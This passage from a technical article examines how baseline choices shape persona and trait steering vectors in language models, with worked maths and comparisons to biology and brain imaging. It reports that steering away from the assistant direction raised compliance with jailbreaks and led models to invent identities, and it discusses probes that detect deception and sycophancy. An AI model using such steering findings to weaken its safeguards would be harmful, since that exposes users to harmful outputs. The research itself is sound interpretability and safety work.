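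These vectors were plain averages, with no default subtracted. Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean of all the character vectors from each one, then applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Four components explained 70% of the variance for Gemma, eight for Qwen and nineteen for Llama.

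The first component had bards, ghosts and leviathans towards one end and consultants, reviewers and evaluators towards the other. The characters' positions along it correlated above 0.92 across the three models, while the later components were less similar. The default answers lay near the consultants.

A shared baseline cannot explain this component, because centring removes anything that all the character vectors have in common, and the analysis that found the component did not use the default answers. But some of the variation may come from the sorting, because a set that contains both "fully robot" and "somewhat robot" will vary in how far the model has stopped presenting itself as an AI.

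Lu and colleagues then repeated the analysis for 240 traits. This time they subtracted the mean activation under prompts against each trait from the mean under prompts for it, so they again used no default answers. The first component ran from traits like "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" to traits like "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". These are roughly the traits one expects of an assistant and the traits one expects its developers to discourage. Something like assistant-likeness therefore appears even in vectors without a common default.

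This direction is not the first component in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of one of the three models, the first component did not clearly separate the assistant-like characters, and the default was not at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend defining the Assistant Axis more simply, as the mean activation over default answers minus the mean of the vectors for characters that the model fully played.

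At the middle layer, the cosine between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 in all three models, so at least half of the axis's squared length (0.71² ≈ 0.5) lies along the main direction in which characters differ. The rest, possibly nearly half, could reflect more mundane differences between the conditions, such as the missing system prompt in a fifth of the default answers and the ban on mentioning AI in the others. But these differences may not explain all of it, because Lu and colleagues found that limiting the drift of activations along the axis prevented more harmful answers than limiting it along the first component.

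They also tested the effect of adding the axis to the activations at a middle layer. In one test, they prompted the models to play 50 characters close to the assistant, such as a lawyer or a debugger, and asked questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, the models tended to reply that they were an AI in that role. Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to claim a new identity. Qwen often invented a human biography, Gemma tended to use nonhuman names, and Llama did both about equally.

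With stronger steering, the models sometimes shifted into mystical, theatrical prose, regardless of the prompt. Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the research, suggests in its summary that this may be a shared behaviour at the extreme of "average role-playing". The phrase fairly describes the other end of the axis, which Lu and colleagues obtained by averaging over all the characters.

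A second test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that try to get harmful answers by asking the model to play a compliant character. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of harmful question asked without a jailbreak. Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, and the model often redirected the request instead of refusing it. Steering away from the assistant slightly increased harmful answers.

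The axis even had an effect in base models, which have no assistant character. Lu and colleagues had these models continue openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more continuations about therapists and consultants, and fewer about people with a spiritual purpose.

### The axis is the offset with its sign reversed

Lu and colleagues did not set out to measure a shared offset, but their definition gives one exactly. Write m̄ for the average of the character means. The axis is

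a = m_0 − m̄

Now suppose that a researcher takes the same characters and subtracts the default mean from each, which gives the vectors v_i of the previous section. Their average, the shared offset s, is m̄ − m_0, so

s = −a and v_i = −a + t_i

This is an identity, not an empirical finding, so it holds in any model and for any list of characters, as long as both calculations use the same characters, answers and layer. It would hold even in Llama 3.1 70B, where the first component was something else. It would also hold if the conditions differed only in a date header, in which case the "axis" would represent a date header. The empirical part of Lu and colleagues' work is the evidence that, in the models they studied, their difference of means represents much more than something like a date header.

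The list of characters also affects what the axis represents. The 275 characters on this list, from editors to leviathans, probably have little in common except that they are not the assistant.

When the researcher with the three prompts adds her "cheerful" vector to the activations with strength α, by the identity she adds αt_i, which is specific to cheerfulness, and also moves the model a distance of α|a| away from the assistant. The same goes for "lazy" and "evil". If the model then invents a name for itself or complies with a request it would normally refuse, the cause may be the movement away from the assistant rather than the named trait.

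So the offset can affect behaviour without representing any one of the traits. Lu and colleagues had models play each of the 275 characters for one turn, then asked harmful questions in the next. The models complied more often when the first answer was further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the demon complied more often than the angel, although the two were about equally far from the assistant. Vectors for the two, built against the default, would contain about the same amount of the offset, so the difference between an angel and a demon would have to be in the rest of each vector.

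## Choosing a baseline before extracting vectors

A researcher who wants the part of a vector that separates a demon from an angel can avoid much of the offset by choosing a suitable baseline. The six main options cancel different components of the vector, and the right one depends on whether she wants to steer with the vectors or compare them.

Written out, her three trait prompts could be:

- "You are an evil assistant who wants to do harm."
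- "You are a lazy assistant who does the bare minimum."
- "You are a cheerful assistant who is upbeat about everything."

The questions and the averaging stay as before, and only the baseline changes from one option to the next.

### The average over broad text

When Jorgensen and colleagues proposed subtracting an average over training text in 2023, they split each activation into three parts:

x_i = α_i f + b + v_i

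The model's activation on text i can be written as α_i f + v_i + b, where f represents the target behaviour, α_i is how strongly the text shows it, b is a bias common to all the model's activations, and v_i is everything else about the text. If the v_i average to zero over the target texts, the mean activation is αf + b, where α is the mean of the α_i. The mean over training text is roughly b, so subtracting it from the target mean leaves roughly αf.

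One experiment on story genres shows the effect of subtracting a baseline, in this case the average activation over training text. GPT-3.5 wrote 200 short stories each for fantasy, science fiction and sports, and GPT-2 XL's activations were averaged over each set to see which words each average favoured. Without any subtraction, the top five words at layer 29 were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With the training-text average subtracted, the top words included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports. Steering GPT-2 Small with genre vectors centred in this way made it use more words from the target genre.

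They also tested function vectors, which are average activations at the end of prompts that contain worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding a function vector should make the model do the task without examples. At layer 15 of GPT-J, subtracting the training-text average raised accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French. The subtraction didn't help at every layer, and how far a layer's activations were from zero did not seem to predict where it would help.

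Postmus and Abreu (2024) repeated the comparison on GPT-J in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, using the best layer and settings for each method. Accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on naming capital cities and from 93% to 95% on capitalising words.

These experiments compare subtracting the mean activation over broad text with subtracting nothing. They show that the global mean should be subtracted, but every baseline discussed here does that, so the experiments don't help choose between them. For trait vectors, the weak assumption is that the v_i average to zero. Anything the target texts share besides the behaviour stays in the average, and subtracting the mean over ordinary web text won't remove it.

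There is a hint of this in the genre vectors themselves. At the first layer, even after the subtraction, the words that the fantasy and science-fiction vectors pointed away from most strongly included "News", "Reply" and "USD" for both genres. These look like traces of the web pages in the baseline, and they have nothing to do with elves or spaceships. (Reading words off such an early layer is unreliable, so this is only suggestive.)

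Larger studies have since tended to average over closely related text instead. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from short stories about each emotion. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the same procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Both subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. Since every emotion had stories on the same 100 topics, this cancels the effects of the topics and the storytelling style as well as the global mean.

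Sofroniew and colleagues still used neutral text in a later step, because they found that things unrelated to emotion could affect activation along their vectors. They found the main directions in which activations vary over neutral dialogues, took enough of them to explain half of that variance, and projected them out of every emotion vector. In Hollowell's replication, this removed 18% of the vectors' variance. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), which tests a similar clean-up, warns that it may also discard information about sentiment.

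For the three-prompt example, a broad-text baseline would be a few thousand passages from web pages, with no system prompt, questions or chat template. The vectors for "evil", "lazy" and "cheerful" would all contain the effects of the template, a character instruction and answering a question. This shared offset is probably the largest of any option. Broad text makes sense if the researcher has only a set of example texts and nothing natural to compare them with, as Jorgensen and colleagues did with genres.

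### The default prompt

The usual baseline for chat models is the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", or no system prompt. Either option needs only one extra condition, however many traits there are.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues say that subtracting default answers isolates the contribution of the role prompt. That is fair, but the contribution includes the full offset s.

A bland system prompt is usually a better baseline than no system prompt, because the effect of simply having a system prompt then cancels. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a neutral system prompt this way in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, which studies how a model can pick up a trait by training on another model's outputs, even when those outputs are only number sequences. The other model, the "teacher", had a system prompt such as "You love cats". They measured how this prompt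 shifted the teacher's activations relative to the neutral one, and found that the resulting vector could largely replace the prompt. Models trained on numbers from a teacher steered with the vector showed the trait far more often than the original model did. When the researchers removed the vector's direction from a teacher that still had its prompt, the trait mostly failed to transfer.

In that experiment, the shared part belongs in the vector because the aim was to reproduce everything the prompt does. It also belongs there when a researcher wants to know how far a deployed model has moved from its normal behaviour, which is roughly what the Assistant Axis measures. But a default baseline is a poor choice for testing whether the "evil" vector resembles the "lazy" one.

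### A placebo prompt

A placebo prompt matches the trait prompts in form and length, but its content is irrelevant. It should give the model a character with none of the traits under study. In the example, it could be "You are a coffee-loving assistant who never drinks tea."

Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had already used a preference for coffee as a comparison in *Who's asking?*, which studied how a model's picture of its user affects its answers. Their personas included altruistic, selfish and curious users, and one who prefers coffee to tea. They wrote about a hundred first-person statements for each persona and built all the vectors in the same way. But the personas described the user, not the model, and they compared the other personas' results with those for the coffee persona instead of subtracting its vector. According to Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, Potertì and colleagues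 (2025) came closer to a placebo baseline by contrasting role-specific prompts with generic ones.

Placebos are more common in tests of behaviour. In *FinPersona-Bench*, Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026) had models trade in a simulated market and repeated an instruction such as "Preserve Capital" at every step. To test whether the content mattered, they put regulatory boilerplate of the same length in the same position. Their results indicate that the repeated instruction's effect came from its content, not its position. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) compares a risk-seeking persona with punctual and detail-oriented control personas in an identical format. On questions about aesthetics and communication, which are unrelated to risk, the risk-seeking persona moved answers out of a band around the middle of the scale 98% of the time. The control personas did so 9% of the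 time on questions unrelated to them.

Even a mild placebo may have some effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models a persona through a series of biographical facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, these facts scored 0.88 on the study's measure of the persona's effect. Biographical facts that did not match the persona scored 0.67, and neutral encyclopaedia facts of the same length and format scored 0.33 to 0.36. On Qwen 3 8B, none of the controls had a positive effect at the layer the researchers used.

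An effect of 0.67 makes the placebo a worse control but a better baseline, because the subtraction removes whatever the placebo shares with the trait prompts. If the Llama result carries over to trait vectors, an irrelevant character should make a better baseline than irrelevant boilerplate.

A single placebo has a serious drawback, however. Suppose it produces the same character effect c as the trait prompts, and its own content adds t_p. The vectors are then

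v_i = (g + c + t_i) − (g + c + t_p) = t_i − t_p

The character effect is gone, but every vector now points away from coffee. If t_p is as long as the trait-specific parts and unrelated to them, two unrelated traits have a cosine of 0.5. This is no better than a default baseline with an offset of that length.

There are two ways to shrink t_p. One is to choose duller content, but a very dull prompt may not get the model to play a character at all, in which case c won't fully cancel. The safer way is to average over several placebos with unrelated content. For example, the researcher could add:

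- "You are a stamp-collecting assistant who specialises in Portugal."
- "You are a left-handed assistant who grew up by the sea."
- "You are a bird-watching assistant who keeps careful lists."

With k placebos, the squared length of their average content falls to |t_p|²/k, and the cosine between the vectors for unrelated traits falls to 1/(k + 1). The cosine is 0.5 with one placebo, 0.2 with four and 0.1 with nine. These figures are pessimistic because they assume that a placebo trait, such as a taste for coffee, changes the answers as much as a target trait, such as a wish to do harm.

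"Keeps careful lists" is arguably the opposite of lazy, so the fourth placebo may be a bad one. The researcher should read some of the answers before relying on any of them.

### The opposite trait

A two-sided contrast gives each trait its own baseline, made from prompts for the opposite trait. Here the opposites could be:

- "You are a kind assistant who wants to do good."
- "You are a hard-working assistant who does everything thoroughly."
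- "You are a gloomy assistant who is downbeat about everything."

The best-known procedure of this kind for character traits comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). It starts from nothing more than a trait's name and a short description:

1. An automated pipeline writes prompts that should bring out the trait, and others that should bring out its absence or opposite.
2. The model answers a set of questions under both kinds of prompt.
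3. A second model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, which separates usable answers from those where the prompt failed.
4. The researchers average the activations over all the tokens of the answers on each side, then subtract the negative average from the positive one.
5. They add the vector to the model's activations at different layers, to check that it produces the trait and to choose where to apply it.

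*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) details one adaptation. The researchers used 40 questions per trait and three answers per question, each up to 1,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer for the trait and for coherence, on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers then steered at many layers with a fixed strength and, among the layers where coherence stayed at 50 or above, kept the one with the most trait expression.

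Another approach is to contrast texts instead of instructions. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences written for each of five personality traits. Each pair has one sentence showing the high end of the trait and one showing the low end, matched in length, topic and syntax. To steer towards the low end, the paper reverses the vector. This is reasonable for a two-sided contrast, since swapping the high and low sentences would give the same result. Reversing a vector built against the default would also reverse the offset, so subtracting "lazy" would also push the model towards the assistant.

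In a two-sided contrast, both prompts ask the model to play a character, so the effect of the instruction cancels:

v_i = (g + c + t_i⁺) − (g + c + t_i⁻) = t_i⁺ − t_i⁻

Each trait also has its own baseline answers, so no common sampling error enters the vectors.

But a new shared component can take the offset's place. Suppose the model has some direction b for valence, meaning how good or bad a character is. Each bad prompt moves the activations by +b, each good one by −b, and the rest of the trait contributes +r_i on one side and −r_i on the other. For a trait whose positive pole is bad and whose negative pole is good, the contrast is

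v_i = (b + r_i) − (−b − r_i) = 2b + 2r_i

If every trait on the list has this form, every vector contains 2b. The shared offset is now valence, and the vectors for two otherwise unrelated traits have a cosine of |b|²/(|b|² + |r|²). When b is half as long as r, this cosine is 0.2.

"Evil minus kind" and "lazy minus hard-working" both have this form. "Cheerful minus gloomy" reverses the order of the poles, so it contains −2b and its cosine with each of the other two is −0.2. If the researcher instead defined the third trait as gloominess, the order would flip and all three cosines would be 0.2, with no change to the model.

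This matters in practice because lists of traits in safety research often consist of faults. Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination, although they also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. In the study of human–AI interaction, the researchers associate all eight traits with crises. Vectors for such a list may well have positive cosines, but the choice of traits alone would produce them if the model represents valence at all. Including traits where neither pole is better, such as formal versus casual, shows how much of the similarity depends on valence, but not whether b is a real axis in the model or only a feature of the prompts.

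The character effect may not cancel completely either. "You are a kind assistant who wants to do good" is close to what a chat model does anyway, so the model may play a character under the evil prompt but barely play one under the kind prompt. Part of c then stays in the vector. This could be one reason Lu and colleagues still found something like assistant-likeness in their two-sided trait vectors. The negative prompt should be as vivid as the positive one, so a saintly assistant might be a better opposite for an evil assistant than a kind one.

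Using each trait's opposite as its baseline also requires fifty extra conditions for fifty traits, instead of one. Some traits, such as being a pirate, have no clear opposite.

Jorgensen and colleagues compared the two-sided approach with their own by steering GPT-2 Small as it continued toxic comments. They found that the vector for loving text minus broad text reduced toxicity more than the vector for "Love" minus "Hate". However, the first vector came from a dataset of generated paragraphs and the second from a single pair of words, so the result is weak evidence about which baseline is better.

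### The average of all the traits

The fifth option needs no new prompts. The researcher subtracts the average over all the conditions, here "evil", "lazy" and "cheerful", from each condition, as Mejia and colleagues proposed for gene experiments. If she already has vectors built against another baseline, centring them across traits gives the same result.

The proof takes one line. Let v_i = m_i − m_0 for any baseline m_0, and let m̄ be the average of the trait means. The average vector is v̄ = m̄ − m_0, so

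v_i − v̄ = (m_i − m_0) − (m̄ − m_0) = m_i − m̄

Centring the vectors exactly cancels the baseline and its sampling error, for any m_0 and any number of traits. Two researchers who use the same trait answers will have identical vectors after centring, even if one uses a default prompt as the baseline and the other uses web text.

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* uses a variant of ordinary centring in which the baseline for each of eight emotions is the average of the other seven. With k conditions, subtracting the average of the others from m_i, the mean of condition i, gives k/(k − 1) × (m_i − m̄), where m̄ is the average of all k means. Each vector therefore has the same direction as under ordinary centring but is 8/7 as long, and all the cosines are the same.

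Blank and colleagues expected the vectors for different preferences to overlap, because all of them came from prompts about number sequences. They centred the teachers' vectors across traits, and did the same for vectors from the students, the models trained on the teachers' outputs. Each teacher's vector was then highly similar to its own student's, while the cosines between different traits were typically near zero, so the trait-specific part had survived both the training and the centring.

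In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) used centring for monitoring. A linear probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, for example to detect deception. Probes often fail on data unlike their training data because they have learned quirks of the dataset. Mahadik and Skapars therefore tried restricting probes to directions in which personas differ.

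For deception, they prompted Llama 3.2 3B with eight deceptive personas (such as a spin doctor and a "plausible denier"), seven honest ones (such as a fact checker and an archivist) and a default assistant. Each had two versions of its prompt and answered the same ten questions about what to disclose. For sycophancy, they used five flattering personas and five critical ones. Following Lu and colleagues, they then centred the averages across personas and applied principal component analysis.

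The first component cleanly separated harmful from harmless personas, with the default assistant near the harmless group. This isn't very surprising, since the personas came from two opposed groups. The tests on other data are more informative. Without further training, the first component had some success at detecting deception or sycophancy in ten unseen datasets, as did the difference between the two group averages. Probes trained on only the first three components usually transferred better between datasets than probes trained on the full activations, but they sometimes did worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. A combined set of personas also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

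Mahadik and Skapars replicated the main findings on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but they note that they tested only two models and a limited set of personas. Their experiments measured the value of directions that separate personas, and don't show that centring itself helps. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean anyway, and any common baseline cancels when one group average is subtracted from another, so they would have found the same directions with a default baseline or with none.

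As in the gene experiments, centring also removes any real effect that the conditions share, such as vice in a list made up of vices. It changes what each vector means, too. In the three-trait example,

v(evil) = ⅔ m(evil) − ⅓ m(lazy) − ⅓ m(cheerful)

Adding the centred evil vector to the model's activations pushes the model towards evil but also away from laziness and cheerfulness, so it might become diligent and gloomy as well. Adding a fourth trait would change all three existing vectors. With few traits, centring also pushes the average cosine between the vectors well below zero.

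These problems shrink as the list gets longer and more varied. With 171 emotions or 275 characters, no single condition has much weight in the average, so the average can reasonably represent "some emotion" or "some character". It then works much like a large set of placebos.

### A separate baseline sample for each vector

The last option is to keep the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" but collect a separate set of default answers to the same questions for each trait. This removes the shared sampling error but leaves the offset s, as happened when Nicol and colleagues split the control cells in gene experiments.

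If default answers are easy to produce, the researcher can generate more. If she has a fixed number, splitting them among the traits makes each vector noisier. The earlier worked example assumes a scatter of 100, 25 answers per trait, unrelated traits with a squared length of 4, no offset, and independently drawn questions. With 75 default answers shared by all three traits, the expected cosine is 0.14, and the trait-specific part makes up 43% of each vector's squared length. With 25 default answers for each trait, the expected cosine is 0, but the trait-specific share falls to 33%.

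A split baseline is better for comparing vectors, and a pooled one is better for steering with them. She can use the same answers for both. With several hundred default answers and only three traits, the shared error is so small that splitting hardly matters.

### Which baseline to use

A researcher can combine these options, for example by building two-sided contrasts and then centring them, or by giving each trait its own sample of placebo answers. Several placebos are probably the best choice for comparing only three traits, because centring distorts such a short list and the default leaves the whole offset in place. The opposite trait is a sensible first choice for steering with "evil" alone.

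| Baseline | What cancels | What stays in every vector | Cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad text | The global mean | Effects of the template, the character instruction and the style of answer | One average over ordinary text | There are example texts but no natural comparison |
| Default prompt | The global mean, the questions and most of the template | The effect of having any character, and sampling error | One extra condition | The aim is to reproduce or measure a prompt's whole effect |
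| Placebo prompts | The same, plus the character effect as far as the placebos produce it | The placebos' own content, less with more placebos, and sampling error | Several extra conditions, and some checking | Comparing a small number of traits |
| Opposite trait | The character effect, if both prompts are equally vivid | Valence, if every positive pole is bad and every negative pole good | One extra condition per trait | Steering with or monitoring a trait that has a clear opposite |
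| Average of all traits | Everything the traits share, including the original baseline and its error | No common component | No extra answers, but real common features go too, and each vector depends on the list | Comparing many varied traits |
| Separate samples | Whatever the chosen prompt cancels, without shared sampling error | The offset of the chosen prompt | More baseline answers or noisier vectors | Comparing vectors when baseline answers are scarce |

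## Measuring the offset in a set of vectors

A researcher who inherits a set of trait vectors can no longer choose the baseline, but she can estimate how much of each vector comes from it. The six steps below are listed roughly in order of increasing effort. The first two need only the vectors, while the others need the activations the vectors were computed from and sometimes new answers from the model.

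### Step 1: Find each vector's share along the average

The average of the trait vectors, v̄, is the obvious estimate of the shared offset. The share of a vector's squared length that lies along it is the squared cosine between the two:

share_i = (v_i · v̄)² / (|v_i|² |v̄|²)

Unrelated traits don't give a share of zero, because each vector is itself part of the average. Suppose there are k vectors of length L, all at right angles to one another. In the product v_i · v̄, only v_i's own contribution to the average survives, which gives L²/k. The squared length of the average is k × (L/k)², which is also L²/k. So

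share_i = (L²/k)² / (L² × L²/k) = 1/k

This floor is 50% for two vectors, 33% for three, 17% for six (as with the occupation vectors) and 2% for fifty. A share of 40% is therefore only slightly above the floor for three vectors but far above it for fifty.

If the vectors have equal lengths and similar shares, the average cosine between them is

(k × share − 1) / (k − 1)

The three vectors for "evil", "lazy" and "cheerful", with cosines of 0.6 throughout, have a share of 73%.

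She can also compare each vector with the average of the others, which lowers the floor to zero. This underestimates the shared fraction, because the average of the others contains the parts specific to those traits as well as the offset. For six unrelated traits with a true shared fraction of 50%, the full average gives 58% and the average of the others gives 42%.

Biologists use a similar measure. The "systematic variation" score of Viñas Torné and colleagues is the mean cosine, without squaring, between each perturbation's vector and the average perturbation's vector. It averaged 0.41 over their ten datasets. The highest score they report is 0.76, for a dataset whose perturbations all target one cellular process, while a genome-wide dataset scored 0.32. GEARS, the neural network mentioned earlier, seemed to predict perturbations more accurately in datasets with higher scores (correlation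 0.95).

The floor for this score is 1/√k, which is what k unrelated vectors would score. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) report a score of 0.147 for a simulated dataset with 128 perturbations, and call it low. Since 128 unrelated vectors would score 0.09, the formula above gives an average cosine between two perturbations of only about 0.01. This may be partly because the simulation gave each perturbation a random sign, and effects that reverse with the sign tend to cancel in the average.

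Unlike the squared cosine, the unsquared cosine shows whether a vector points against the average. Neither accounts for vector length, and Viñas Torné and colleagues warn that the direction of a short vector is mostly noise. If the model largely ignored one of the trait prompts, that trait's cosines therefore mean little.

### Step 2: Compare the average with the first singular vector

The first singular vector of the set is the unit vector u that maximizes the sum of (v_i · u)². Unlike in principal component analysis, the average should not be subtracted first. The computation requires only the k × k table of dot products between the k vectors.

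Squaring discards the sign, so u can be a direction along which some trait vectors point one way and others point the opposite way. Opposite signs cancel in the average, so the average can't be such a direction. The table shows three sets of six vectors. In the second and third sets, the common component and the specific part each account for half of every vector's squared length.

| Set of six vectors | Share along the average | Share along the first singular vector | Cosine between the two directions |
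|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated traits, no offset | 17% | 17% | No unique singular vector |
| Unrelated traits plus an offset | 58% | 58% | 1 |
| Three traits at each end of an axis, no offset | 8% | 58% | 0 |

The singular vector's share is the same in the last two rows, although one set has an offset and the other has an axis. A common baseline cannot produce the third pattern, because it adds the same offset to every vector. A list of six vices would also produce the second pattern, even with a perfect baseline, if the model represents vice as a direction. Real sets will usually fall between the second and third patterns.

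One unusually long vector can dominate both directions. Scaling all the vectors to the same length and repeating the calculation will show whether that has happened.

### Step 3: Split the baseline sample

Part of the common component may be sampling error in the baseline average, which enters every vector. To measure it, a researcher can divide the default answers into halves A and B, build the "evil" and "lazy" vectors from half A, and take their cosine. She then rebuilds "lazy" from half B and takes its cosine with the original "evil" vector. The drop in cosine is due to shared sampling error, and the remaining similarity is systematic.

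Both cosines should come from half-sized baselines, because halving the sample doubles the squared error. Suppose the scatter per answer is 100, there are 50 answers in each condition, and the offset and the trait-specific parts all have squared lengths of 4. For unrelated traits, the expected cosines are:

- 0.50 with the full baseline for both vectors
- 0.57 with the same half for both
- 0.29 with a different half for each

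Comparing 0.50 with 0.29 would mix up two changes. The 0.29 is itself too low, because noise lengthens the vectors without adding to what they share. If she splits the trait answers as well, she can correct for this:

cos = (v_i^A · v_j^B) / √[(v_i^A · v_i^B)(v_j^A · v_j^B)]

Every product now combines two independent samples, so the errors average out. In the example this gives 4/8, or 0.50, the true shared fraction.

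If all the conditions use the same questions, a researcher should split the data by question, putting the same half of the questions into A for every trait and for the default. Otherwise the content of the questions no longer cancels within each half.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues extracted each role's vector 30 times and compared the averages of random halves. The cosines were above 0.99 on both models, so random variation between answers contributes almost nothing to what the six role vectors share. Every extraction used the same questions, so this doesn't test the effect of the choice of questions. A high cosine between halves is also not evidence against an offset, because an offset reproduces just as well as a trait.

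Brain-imaging researchers encountered this problem much earlier. In *Comparing the similarity and spatial structure of neural representations*, Diedrichsen, Ridgway and colleagues (2011) simulated brain responses to three stimuli, each a pattern over 100 small volumes of brain tissue. The true pairwise correlations between the patterns were 0.8, 0 and −0.2. Every measurement also contained a common pattern, such as one that a cue before each stimulus might evoke, with four times the variance of the stimulus-specific patterns. They simulated five measurements for each stimulus and five for a control condition that contained only the common pattern.

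Diedrichsen and colleagues varied the noise variance from 0.5 to 10. Their settings imply these expected correlations at the two extremes:

| True correlation | Noise 0.5, nothing subtracted | Noise 0.5, control subtracted | Noise 10, nothing subtracted | Noise 10, control subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| −0.2 | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

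Subtracting the control works well when there is little noise. With a lot of noise, it gives two unrelated stimuli a correlation of 0.40 and two negatively related stimuli a correlation of 0.36, because the same random error in the control average enters all three patterns. Subtracting the average of the conditions themselves instead pushes correlations down as noise increases.

Their remedy is never to estimate the common pattern at all. They treat each pattern as a random draw across brain locations, and estimate only the variances and covariances of the patterns. Noise is independent between measurements, so the products of different measurements contain the necessary information:

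- control with any stimulus: the variance of the common pattern
- two different stimuli: that variance plus the covariance of their specific patterns
- two measurements of one stimulus: the common variance plus that stimulus's specific variance

A maximum-likelihood fit, called a random-effects estimate, finds the values that best account for all the products together. In the simulation, it recovered the true correlations at every noise level.

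The method assumes that the common pattern is uncorrelated with the specific ones. For trait vectors, activation coordinates would replace brain locations, and the fit might be poor if a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. The corrected cosine above relies on the same independence between samples and is easier to compute.

Diedrichsen and colleagues also found the problem in real recordings. Seven people moved individual fingers or had them touched during several scanning runs. Patterns for different fingers were much more alike within a run than across runs. The researchers attributed this to noise in the resting baseline, which all the fingers in a run shared.

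### Step 4: Swap the baseline

Replacing the baseline m_0 with another, m_0′, adds the same vector, m_0 − m_0′, to every trait vector. This leaves the differences between the trait vectors unchanged and requires no new trait answers. The useful information is which cosines change.

Suppose the offset and the trait-specific parts have equal lengths. The specific parts of "evil" and "lazy" have a cosine of 0.2, and those of "evil" and "cheerful" have a cosine of −0.2. Measured against the default baseline, the full vectors have cosines of 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. Measured against a baseline that includes the character effect, they have cosines of 0.2 and −0.2. The gap between the two cosines doubles because the offset no longer shrinks it. If the cosine of "evil" and "lazy" stayed at 0.6 against several very different baselines, that would be much stronger evidence of a real similarity.

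The baselines must differ, however. Viñas Torné and colleagues compared two kinds of control cell and found no substantial difference in systematic variation. The gene-editing guide molecule matches nothing in the cell's DNA in one kind, and targets a stretch between genes in the other. Neither perturbs a gene, so both lack whatever gene perturbations have in common. Only three of their datasets had both kinds, and those three had relatively little systematic variation. When they used the average of the perturbed cells as the reference, the mean score over all ten datasets fell from 0.41 to −0.06.

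A new baseline can also bring an offset of its own, as a single placebo does, so several replacements are safer than one.

A researcher who suspects a particular cause can match the conditions on it instead of changing the prompt. In the dataset where many perturbed cells had stopped dividing, Viñas Torné and colleagues discarded perturbed cells until the cell-cycle phases roughly matched those of the controls, and the models' prediction scores fell significantly. For trait vectors, she could similarly keep only answers of similar length, or only those that don't explicitly mention the character.

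### Step 5: Add placebo traits

The previous section used placebo prompts as a baseline. Here the original baseline stays, and the placebos are treated as extra traits, with vectors for a coffee lover, a stamp collector, a bird-watcher and so on. These characters should have little in common except being characters, so whatever their vectors share is an estimate of the offset.

It would be natural to compare cosines, but that can mislead. A placebo's specific part is probably shorter than a real trait's, which makes its shared fraction higher. Suppose the squared lengths are 4 for the offset, 4 for the specific part of a real trait and 1 for that of a placebo. If none of the specific parts are related, the results are:

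| Pair | Cosine | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Two traits | 0.50 | 4 |
| A trait and a placebo | 0.63 | 4 |
| Two placebos | 0.80 | 4 |

The dot product is 4 for every pair, which is the squared length of the offset, even though evil and laziness have a lower cosine than coffee and stamps. She should therefore average the dot products between placebos, using separate baseline halves or a large baseline sample, and subtract that average from the dot product of each pair of traits. If "evil" and "lazy" have a dot product of 4.8, the remaining 0.8 is the dot product of their specific parts. Dividing it by 4 gives a cosine of 0.2.

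Some such outside information is necessary. Diedrichsen and colleagues point out that, without a suitable control, conditions may correlate positively either because they share a strong common component or because their specific patterns are similar.

A short calculation shows why the vectors cannot settle it. When the offset is uncorrelated with the specific parts, the data determine only the sums

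v_i · v_j = |s|² + t_i · t_j

Taking some amount a away from |s|² and adding it to every t_i · t_j, including each t_i · t_i, leaves all the sums unchanged. Suppose that "evil", "lazy" and "cheerful" each have a squared length of 8 and that every pair has a dot product of 4. These accounts all fit perfectly:

| Squared length of the offset | Squared length of each specific part | Cosine between specific parts |
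|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.50 |

More answers would make the 8 and the 4 more precise but wouldn't help choose between the rows. More traits might narrow the range, but the same trade would still be possible.

Diedrichsen and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with an anchor, which can be a control condition or an assumption. The control condition must contain the common component and be equally unlike all the conditions of interest. The default prompt does not qualify, because it has no character instruction. The assumption is that certain pairs of specific patterns are uncorrelated. In the finger experiment, they assumed this for different fingers, so they compared the similarity between moving a finger and feeling a touch on it with the similarity between pairs of different fingers.

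Measuring the offset with placebo traits assumes that the placebo characters, such as coffee lovers and stamp collectors, have nothing in common beyond being characters. If they are all pleasant hobbyists, their pleasantness will count as part of the offset, and the researcher will subtract too much from pairs of pleasant traits. Including a few dull or irritable characters among the placebos would help.

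### Step 6: Shuffle the labels

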